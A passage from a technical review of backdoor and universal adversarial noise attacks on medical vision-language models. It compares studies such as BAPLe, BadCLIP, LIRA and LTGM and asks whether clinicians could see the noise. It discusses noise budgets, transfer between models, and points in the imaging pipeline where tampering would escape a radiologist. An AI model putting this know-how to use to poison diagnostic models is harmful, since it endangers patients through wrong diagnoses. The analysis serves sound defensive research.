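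The evidence is thinner for medical vision-language models. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tried to make these models report a plausible but wrong diagnosis. They computed the noise on four versions of CLIP and confined it to the image background, away from the organ or lesion. The noise misled models they had no access to during the optimisation, including GPT-5 and two specialised medical models. However, they ran 300 optimisation steps for each image, so an attacker would have to compute new noise for each patient. Their default noise budget was 16/255, twice BAPLe's. On QwenVL, one of the open models, an automated judge's score for the attack fell from 0.74 at that budget to 0.57 at 8/255 and 0.43 at 4/255.

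*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) also covers only noise made for individual images and leaves universal noise to future work. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one pattern for all images, combined with a fixed word substitution in the text, but attacks general-purpose models. A limited search found no test of a single targeted pattern on an untampered medical vision-language model.

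### The missing control

The direct test is to add the attacker's noise to images and classify them with a clean prompt. Let $S(p,\delta)$ be the attack success rate with prompt $p$ and noise $\delta$ on images from outside the target class. The attacker trains $p_b$ and $\delta_b$ together, and a hospital trains a clean prompt $p_c$ in the usual way. If $S(p_b,\delta_b)$ is 99% and $S(p_c,\delta_b)$ is 3%, the noise is a backdoor trigger. If $S(p_c,\delta_b)$ is instead 95%, the noise is a universal adversarial perturbation, and the tampered prompt adds only four percentage points to the success rate.

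A further test would train new noise $\delta_c$ against the clean prompt, with the same budget. If $S(p_c,\delta_b)$ is 3% and $S(p_c,\delta_c)$ is 95%, then the original noise depended on the backdoor, but the attacker could have done nearly as well without changing the prompt.

The BAPLe, BadCLIP and BAPLe++ papers don't report either test. Hanif and colleagues trained clean prompts for all twelve pairs of model and dataset but report only the prompts' clean accuracy. Khan and colleagues also report only clean accuracy for the prompts they trained without DePLe's anchor. In their transfer experiments, they always transferred the prompt and the noise together.

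Bai and colleagues twice came close to answering this question. They measured how similar the image vector is to the target's text vector when the trigger affects only the image encoder, only the prompt, both or neither. The similarity was highest on average when it affected both, but the same backdoored network generated the prompts in all four cases, so there was no comparison with a clean one. BadCLIP's warm-up, which trains only the noise, also amounts to computing a universal adversarial perturbation, because the prompt network has not yet been trained on poisoned images. The success rate at the end of the warm-up would show how well the noise works without a backdoor, but the paper doesn't report it.

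BAPLe's run with two training images per class may be an accidental control. Its results suggest that it had no poisoned images, in which case its prompt was clean and its noise never moved from the starting values. Its 0.8% success rate would then be the visible patch's rate against a clean prompt, compared with 82.8% against a prompt trained on the patch. That would make the patch a genuine backdoor trigger, at least for PLIP on Kather. The run would not be evidence about learned noise, because its noise would have been untrained.

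### What survives a change of prompt

The best indirect evidence comes from DePLe, which trains a new prompt on clean images while the encoder and the attacker's trigger stay the same. To interpret the success that remains, one needs to know how often the repaired prompt would choose the target class by mistake. With $C$ equally common classes and clean accuracy $a$, the average over all target classes is

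$$\frac{1-a}{C-1}$$

The table compares this estimate with the measured rates for the pair where DePLe worked best and the four pairs where the attack still succeeded more than half the time. The estimate uses nine classes for Kather and two for the other collections.

| Model and images | Attack success after DePLe | Expected from ordinary mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|
| MedCLIP, COVID-X | 5.1% | 17% |
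| BioMedCLIP, COVID-X | 54.4% | 17% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 51.6% | 13% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 66.4% | 10% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 66.6% | 0.5% |

The clearest evidence comes from QuiltNet on Kather. The repaired prompt classified 96.2% of clean images correctly, but the trigger still sent two thirds of the images to the attacker's chosen class. Noise that only scrambled the images would send about one in nine there. The patch is probably not responsible, since a BadNets patch succeeded only 15.1% of the time on this model and dataset, even with a prompt trained for it. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from noise that works without the attacker's prompt.

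This is plausible because the new prompt comes before the same class names as the old one and has to fit the same kinds of tissue, so the two text vectors for "normal colon lining" may point in similar directions. If they do, noise that pushes images towards one will also push them towards the other.

It is tempting to read the 5.1% for MedCLIP as proof of the opposite, that the noise there was harmless without the backdoor. But DePLe doesn't produce an ordinary clean prompt. It also pushes the class vectors away from their old positions, which can turn them against the noise. Suppose the noise adds a vector $d$ to the image vector. Ignoring changes in length, the target's lead over another class $j$ changes by

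$$d\cdot(w_t-w_j)$$

In the earlier example, "normal" trails by 0.04 on the pneumonia X-ray. If the noise raises its relative score by 0.10 with the backdoored prompt and by 0.05 with an ordinary clean one, the attack works with both. If DePLe has moved the text vectors so that the noise lowers that score by 0.02 instead, the attack fails and "normal" trails by 0.06. This wider gap would explain a success rate below the rate of ordinary mistakes.

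A low rate after DePLe is therefore consistent with both explanations, while a high rate is fairly strong evidence that the noise can work alone. An ordinary clean prompt might be more vulnerable than the repaired one, since nothing pushes it away from the arrangement the noise was fitted to. An attacker could also fit new noise to the repaired prompt, which Khan and colleagues didn't try.

BadCLIP gives mixed evidence. After Bai and colleagues trained a backdoored model further on clean images of everyday objects, the attack still worked on 98.9% of images from the classes used in training, either because the backdoor survived or because the noise works without it. Their version with a fixed prompt usually worked on those classes but almost never on new ones, although the encoder and the noise were the same. This suggests that the noise was closely fitted to particular text vectors, unless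 the new list of answers left out the original target class.

### Where the backdoor probably matters

CLIP-Inspector provides the strongest evidence that tampering with a model helps noise fool it. Its search for noise reached 95% success on a BadCLIP model but at most 34% on a clean one. The search was short, and a longer one would probably do better against the clean model, but such a wide gap still suggests that the backdoor made the model much easier to fool.

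Pang and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They alternately adjusted the input and the model, and found that each change made the other more effective, including in a skin cancer classifier. An attacker who can change both can therefore reach the same success rate with fainter noise or a smaller change to the model. However, their attack changes the classifier's own parameters, and a prompt gives the attacker much less to adjust.

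LIRA also trains the classifier itself, so the network can learn to respond to noise it used to ignore. LIRA's performance barely changed when Doan and colleagues varied the noise budget a hundredfold, which would be very odd for ordinary adversarial noise. So LIRA's noise is much more likely to be a true backdoor trigger than BAPLe's, whose success with PLIP on Kather depended heavily on a budget of 8/255.

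### If the noise works alone

A hospital that can trust its supplier, or trains its own prompt, is safe from a planted backdoor but not from universal noise. To make the noise, the attacker needs only the public encoder, the class names and some suitable images. The attacker doesn't have to deal with the hospital until it is time to alter a scan, so vetting suppliers and cleaning prompts would not prevent the attack.

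Keeping the choice of model secret offers limited protection. Hirano and colleagues found that targeted noise made for Inception V3 did not work on other network designs, but the pattern made by Wang and colleagues transferred between pathology encoders. There are also few public medical encoders, so an attacker could prepare a pattern for each.

A more direct remedy is to make the encoder less sensitive to such noise. Hirano and colleagues computed ten universal patterns, added them to half of the training images and trained the network for five more epochs. They then attacked it with newly computed noise, and repeated the cycle five times. The success rate of targeted attacks on retinal scans and chest X-rays fell from about 95% to the level of random noise, and accuracy on clean images didn't drop. On skin images the success rate fell only to about 30%, compared with 10% for random noise,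 and untargeted noise still changed 82% of the predictions.

This retraining is expensive and changes the encoder, so the developers of models such as PLIP would have to do it, and hospitals would then need new prompts. In the meantime, a hospital can measure its exposure by training noise against its own clean prompt at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. If 8 levels are enough to make the classifier label most images "normal", the hospital needs to protect the path between the scanner and the classifier, even if it chose its prompt carefully.

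## Would a clinician notice the noise?

Researchers often call a trigger "imperceptible" when they have shown only that it changes each pixel by a small amount. Claiming that ordinary people cannot see the change is stronger, and claiming that a radiologist or pathologist would miss it while reading a scan is stronger still. Clinicians know what normal tissue looks like, and they zoom in and adjust the contrast to find faint irregularities. But they are looking for disease and usually have no reason to suspect tampering.

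Hanif and colleagues call BAPLe's noise imperceptible, but they report no test with viewers and no PSNR or SSIM, which score how closely an altered image matches the original. Yang and colleagues report both scores for LTGM, their CT attack, and otherwise judge from example images that the trigger is invisible. Neither team reports asking clinicians whether they could see the noise.

### How small the changes are

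The noise budgets in these studies differ widely. LIRA used the smallest. The largest comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, the journal version of the study of pathology encoders described earlier. The table shows what each budget permits on an image with 256 grey levels:

| Largest change per pixel | Share of the grey range | PSNR if every pixel changes by that much | Where it was used |
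|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1.3 levels | 0.5% | 46.0 dB | LIRA |
| 2 levels | 0.8% | 42.1 dB | BAPLe, weak setting |
| 4 levels | 1.6% | 36.1 dB | BadCLIP |
| 8 levels | 3.1% | 30.1 dB | BAPLe, normal setting |
| 20 levels | 7.8% | 22.1 dB | Wang and colleagues |

LTGM reports a PSNR of 42 decibels, about the same as BAPLe's at 2 levels. At that setting, though, BAPLe's noise did not raise the success rate above that of its visible patch alone.

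Whether such scores count as invisible depends on the threshold used. *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, a study of computer-generated scenes, uses a PSNR of 30 decibels and describes it as commonly accepted. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* cites earlier work for a stricter threshold, a PSNR above 40 decibels and an SSIM above 0.985. The 10-decibel difference means the looser threshold allows ten times as much squared error. BAPLe's noise always meets the looser threshold, though by only a tenth of a decibel in the worst case, and could easily fail the stricter one. LTGM's PSNR meets both thresholds, but its SSIM of 0.979 is slightly too low for the stricter one.

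The looser rule seems particularly unsafe. In the study of computer-generated scenes, the average PSNR was 36.7 decibels, but some pixels changed by as much as 55 grey levels.

### What the scores miss

PSNR doesn't depend on where the changes are. Suppose someone writes a word across a chest X-ray by brightening 5% of the pixels by 8 levels. The image stays within BAPLe's budget and has a PSNR of 43 decibels, better than LTGM's, but a radiologist might well read the word. If the same changes were scattered at random, the PSNR would be identical and the changes much harder to spot. Learned noise can also form visible structures, because nothing in gradient descent makes it look random.

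SSIM at least takes the surroundings into account. With the usual constants, noise of plus or minus 8 levels gives an SSIM of about 0.48 in a perfectly uniform area, but about 0.97 in a textured area with a grey-level standard deviation of 32. The average SSIM over a whole X-ray can therefore be high even if the noise stands out in the dark background.

For the same reason, scores from one kind of image may not apply to another. BadCLIP's noise had an average SSIM of 0.964 on everyday photographs. In *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, images of cell nuclei scored only about 0.90 under a standard adversarial attack with a budget of 0.01, which is 2.6 levels if pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With a budget of 0.05, the score was 0.79.

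Histopathology has a similar problem within a single collection. Lymphocytes form a dense, speckled texture that could hide a lot of noise, but Wang and colleagues note that images of fat are mostly empty background. BAPLe adds the same pattern to both, so noise that a pathologist would miss among lymphocytes may be visible in fat.

Both scores also apply to only one contrast setting. If a radiologist doubles the contrast of an X-ray, a change of 8 levels becomes 16 and the PSNR falls by 6 decibels. Zooming in makes fine grain easier to see, and zooming out smooths it out.

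### Eight grey levels on a CT scan

Contrast matters most in CT. Each point in a scan has a value in *Hounsfield units* (HU), which measure how strongly it absorbs X-rays. Water is 0 HU and air is −1,000 HU. The full range is too wide to display clearly with 256 grey levels, so clinicians choose a *window*, the range of values that the grey levels cover. Everything below the window appears black and everything above it appears white. A lung window might span 1,500 HU and a brain window 80 HU.

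One grey level therefore represents a different amount of absorption in each window. BAPLe was not tested on CT, but its budget converts as follows:

| Window | Width | 8 grey levels | Assumed scanner noise | Noise after adding the trigger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lung | 1,500 HU | 47 HU | 10 HU | 48 HU |
| Soft tissue | 400 HU | 12.5 HU | 10 HU | 16 HU |
| Brain | 80 HU | 2.5 HU | 4 HU | 4.7 HU |

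The scanner noise figures are round numbers for illustration, because real noise depends on the dose, the slice thickness and the reconstruction method. The last column combines the two kinds of noise as if they were unrelated and every pixel moved by the full 8 levels. Under these assumptions, the scanner's own noise could hide the trigger in the brain window but not in the lung window.

Changing the window can also expose a trigger. A change of 47 HU in the original scan spans 8 grey levels in the lung window but 30 in the soft-tissue window. A change of 2.5 HU is less than half a grey level in the lung window, so rounding would usually erase it before it reached a classifier that uses that window.

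Yang and colleagues don't state the range of Hounsfield units (HU) in their images. If the range was 1,500 HU, the typical error at their recommended strength was about 12 HU. By the earlier estimate, the trigger causes a third of the squared error, so its own typical error would be about 7 HU. That is less than the noise assumed here for a body scan, so LTGM's trigger could plausibly be hard to see in a single slice.

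Clinicians scroll through many slices. Scanner noise changes from one slice to the next, but LTGM adds the same pattern to every slice. As the anatomy moves past, the pattern would stay still, like dirt on a window. Clinicians also sometimes average neighbouring slices. If the scanner noise is independent across 25 slices, averaging them reduces it from 10 HU to 2 HU, but the trigger remains at 7 HU. Yang and colleagues tested the trigger on separate images and did not examine either effect.

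### What people saw in LIRA's test

LIRA has better evidence on human viewers, but the images in the test were photographs of German traffic signs. Doan and colleagues randomly chose 25 of them and made a triggered copy of each. They explained to 40 people how the attack works and asked them which of the 50 images were genuine, which gave 2,000 answers. The table shows the share of wrong answers for LIRA and four older triggers:

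| Trigger | Wrong on triggered images | Wrong on clean images | Wrong overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Visible patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended picture | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Artificial reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| WaNet's warping | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| LIRA's noise | 60.8% | 40.0% | 50.4% |

The participants accepted 60.8% of LIRA's images as genuine, and 60.0% of the clean ones. They preferred the answer "genuine" for both kinds of image and could not tell them apart. With WaNet, they rejected 61.4% of the warped images and only 17.4% of the clean ones, apparently helped by clues such as round signs that were no longer quite round. Some of the figures for older triggers match those from WaNet's own inspection test, so Doan and colleagues may have reused them.

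This is good evidence that people cannot see LIRA's noise on traffic signs, even when they know what to look for. It is much weaker evidence about BAPLe, whose noise budget is six times as large. Doan and colleagues consider noise below 0.01 (2.6 grey levels) usually invisible, even on plain images of handwritten digits. BAPLe's normal budget is about three times that.

### One doctor and three tissue images

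The closest test with a clinician comes from Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They added adversarial noise to three small images of kidney tumour tissue at 50 strengths, from 0 to 0.5. A medical doctor, who did not know each image's noise strength, judged whether each image had detectable noise. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the doctor's detection threshold.

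The threshold was 0.19 for noise made against a ResNet (a conventional image network) and 0.13 for noise made against a vision transformer (a newer design). Much weaker noise, at a strength of 0.0015, reduced the ResNet's AUROC for distinguishing three types of kidney cancer from 0.960 to 0.429.

Comparing the doctor's thresholds with BAPLe's noise requires the pixel scale, which the published description doesn't give. If black is 0 and white is 1, the thresholds were about 48 and 33 grey levels, far above BAPLe's 8. However, programs often divide pixel values by their standard deviation before passing them to a network. For everyday photographs, the standard deviation is about 57 grey levels, which would put the thresholds at about 11 and 7. BAPLe's noise would then be close to what the doctor could see.

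Wang and colleagues' results make the higher thresholds hard to believe, because they show that noise can be visible well below 33 levels, at least on some tissue. The team described tissue images with noise of up to 20 levels as "visually almost indistinguishable" from the originals, but reported "clear visual perturbations" when they added the same pattern to tumour images from another collection.

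The doctor's threshold is also an estimate from one person and three images. It marks the strength at which the doctor would report noise about half the time, so the doctor would sometimes notice weaker noise too. A hospital with many pathologists would need to know how often the most observant of them would see the noise.

### Can radiologists spot altered images?

Larger studies have tested radiologists on other kinds of manipulation. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) trained generative networks to insert cancer into normal mammograms or remove it from those that showed cancer. The altered images fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly.

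Five breast imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Afterwards, the researchers showed them 100 examples of an original, its altered copy and the difference between the two, and tested them again on 440 new images. The table shows how many altered images each reader identified and how many real images the reader failed to recognise as real:

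| Experience | Altered images identified, before training | Real images misjudged, before | Altered images identified, after training | Real images misjudged, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 years | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the four more experienced readers recognise altered images with little or no increase in mistakes on real ones. The figures support this for only one of them, the reader with 12 years of experience. The reader with 13 years found more altered images after training but also mistook real ones for altered ones more often, by the same amount. After training, the least experienced reader rejected real images more often than altered ones.

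Newer studies have used entirely synthetic X-rays. ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) describes a test in which only 7 of 17 radiologists realised, without being told, that some images were synthetic. Once they knew, they judged 75% of images correctly in a set that included X-rays from GPT-4o and 70% in a set that included some from RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), accuracy did not increase with years of experience. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026), radiologists identified 45.0% of synthetic X-rays and wrongly rejected 7.6% of real ones.

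None of these studies tested faint noise added to a real image. A noise trigger leaves the anatomy unchanged, so it would not produce the unnaturally smooth bones or excessive symmetry that can appear in a synthetic X-ray. ReachMD also lists uniform grain or noise among the clues to synthetic images, so radiologists may look at an image's texture. The 7 out of 17 result is probably the most relevant, because a radiologist at work would not be expecting a trigger either. LIRA's participants and the five mammography readers knew they had to judge whether images were real, which should make tampering easier to notice.

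A better test would mix triggered images into clinicians' ordinary diagnostic work. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* shows that this is practical. Ten radiologists used equipment of their choice to read 720 mammography exams, blurred to different degrees, and decided whether each breast had a malignancy. A study of noise triggers could use the same design and also record whether anyone complained about the images.

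### The model and the clinician see different copies

A clinician can notice the noise only if it is in the copy they look at. Models often receive a smaller copy with fewer grey levels, while the clinician opens the original. Zhou and colleagues shrank 16-bit mammograms of up to 4,096 by 3,328 pixels to at most 1,728 by 1,408. Yang and colleagues resized their CT images to 256 by 256.

If an attacker adds the noise after the software has copied the image for the model, the clinician never sees it. The trigger then doesn't have to be faint, and a black square would work as well. The noise budget would matter only if someone later inspected the model's inputs or an automatic check looked for obvious marks.

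The noise reaches both the clinician and the model only if it is added before their copies of the image separate. It could be added to the stored original or, as in LTGM, to the scanner's readings. It would then have to survive everything the software does to prepare the model's copy.

Shrinking the image could by itself remove most of the noise. When software reduces a 4,096-by-3,328 mammogram to 224 by 224, each new pixel covers about 270 old ones. If the noise shifts every original pixel up or down at random by 8 levels and the software averages the pixels, the typical change in the smaller copy is about half a level, and rounding erases much of what remains. Gradual variations across the image survive better, but on the original they look like broad smudges rather than fine grain. A test on the model's small copy therefore doesn't show what a radiologist would see on the full-size image.

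The evidence on other image processing is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing the images largely restored the accuracy of pathology classifiers, although it also removed detail that a diagnosis might need. The noise worked again when they designed it to account for the smoothing. In BAPLe++, heavy JPEG compression weakened the attack but didn't stop it. These tests are weak evidence of whether the noise would survive the processing steps between a full-size hospital image and the model, and neither BAPLe nor LTGM has been tested under those steps.

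In pathology, the image the clinician sees may be closer to the one the model receives. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues cut microscope slides into squares at a fine resolution instead of shrinking the whole slide, so a pathologist who zoomed in could see nearly the same detail as the model. But they also adjusted the colours to compensate for differences in staining, which would alter any noise already in the scan. And a pathologist who looks at the glass slide through a microscope would not see a digital trigger.

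### Catching the error without seeing the noise

A clinician can stop the attack without seeing the noise. Zhou and colleagues argue that adversarial noise may be easy for an expert to catch because the wrong diagnosis doesn't match the visible anatomy. A radiologist who sees pneumonia in an X-ray labeled "normal" can overrule the classifier without knowing why it failed. The altered mammograms were more dangerous in this respect because the cancer appeared or disappeared in the image as well as in the model's answer.

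This safeguard works only if a clinician reads the image soon enough and doesn't simply accept the model's answer. If a hospital uses the classifier to decide which X-rays to read first, a patient whose pneumonia it missed could wait hours behind less urgent cases. Some predictions are also impossible to check by eye. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from a tissue image whether a patient will respond to a therapy. A pathologist looking at the image would have no way to tell that the prediction was wrong until after the treatment.
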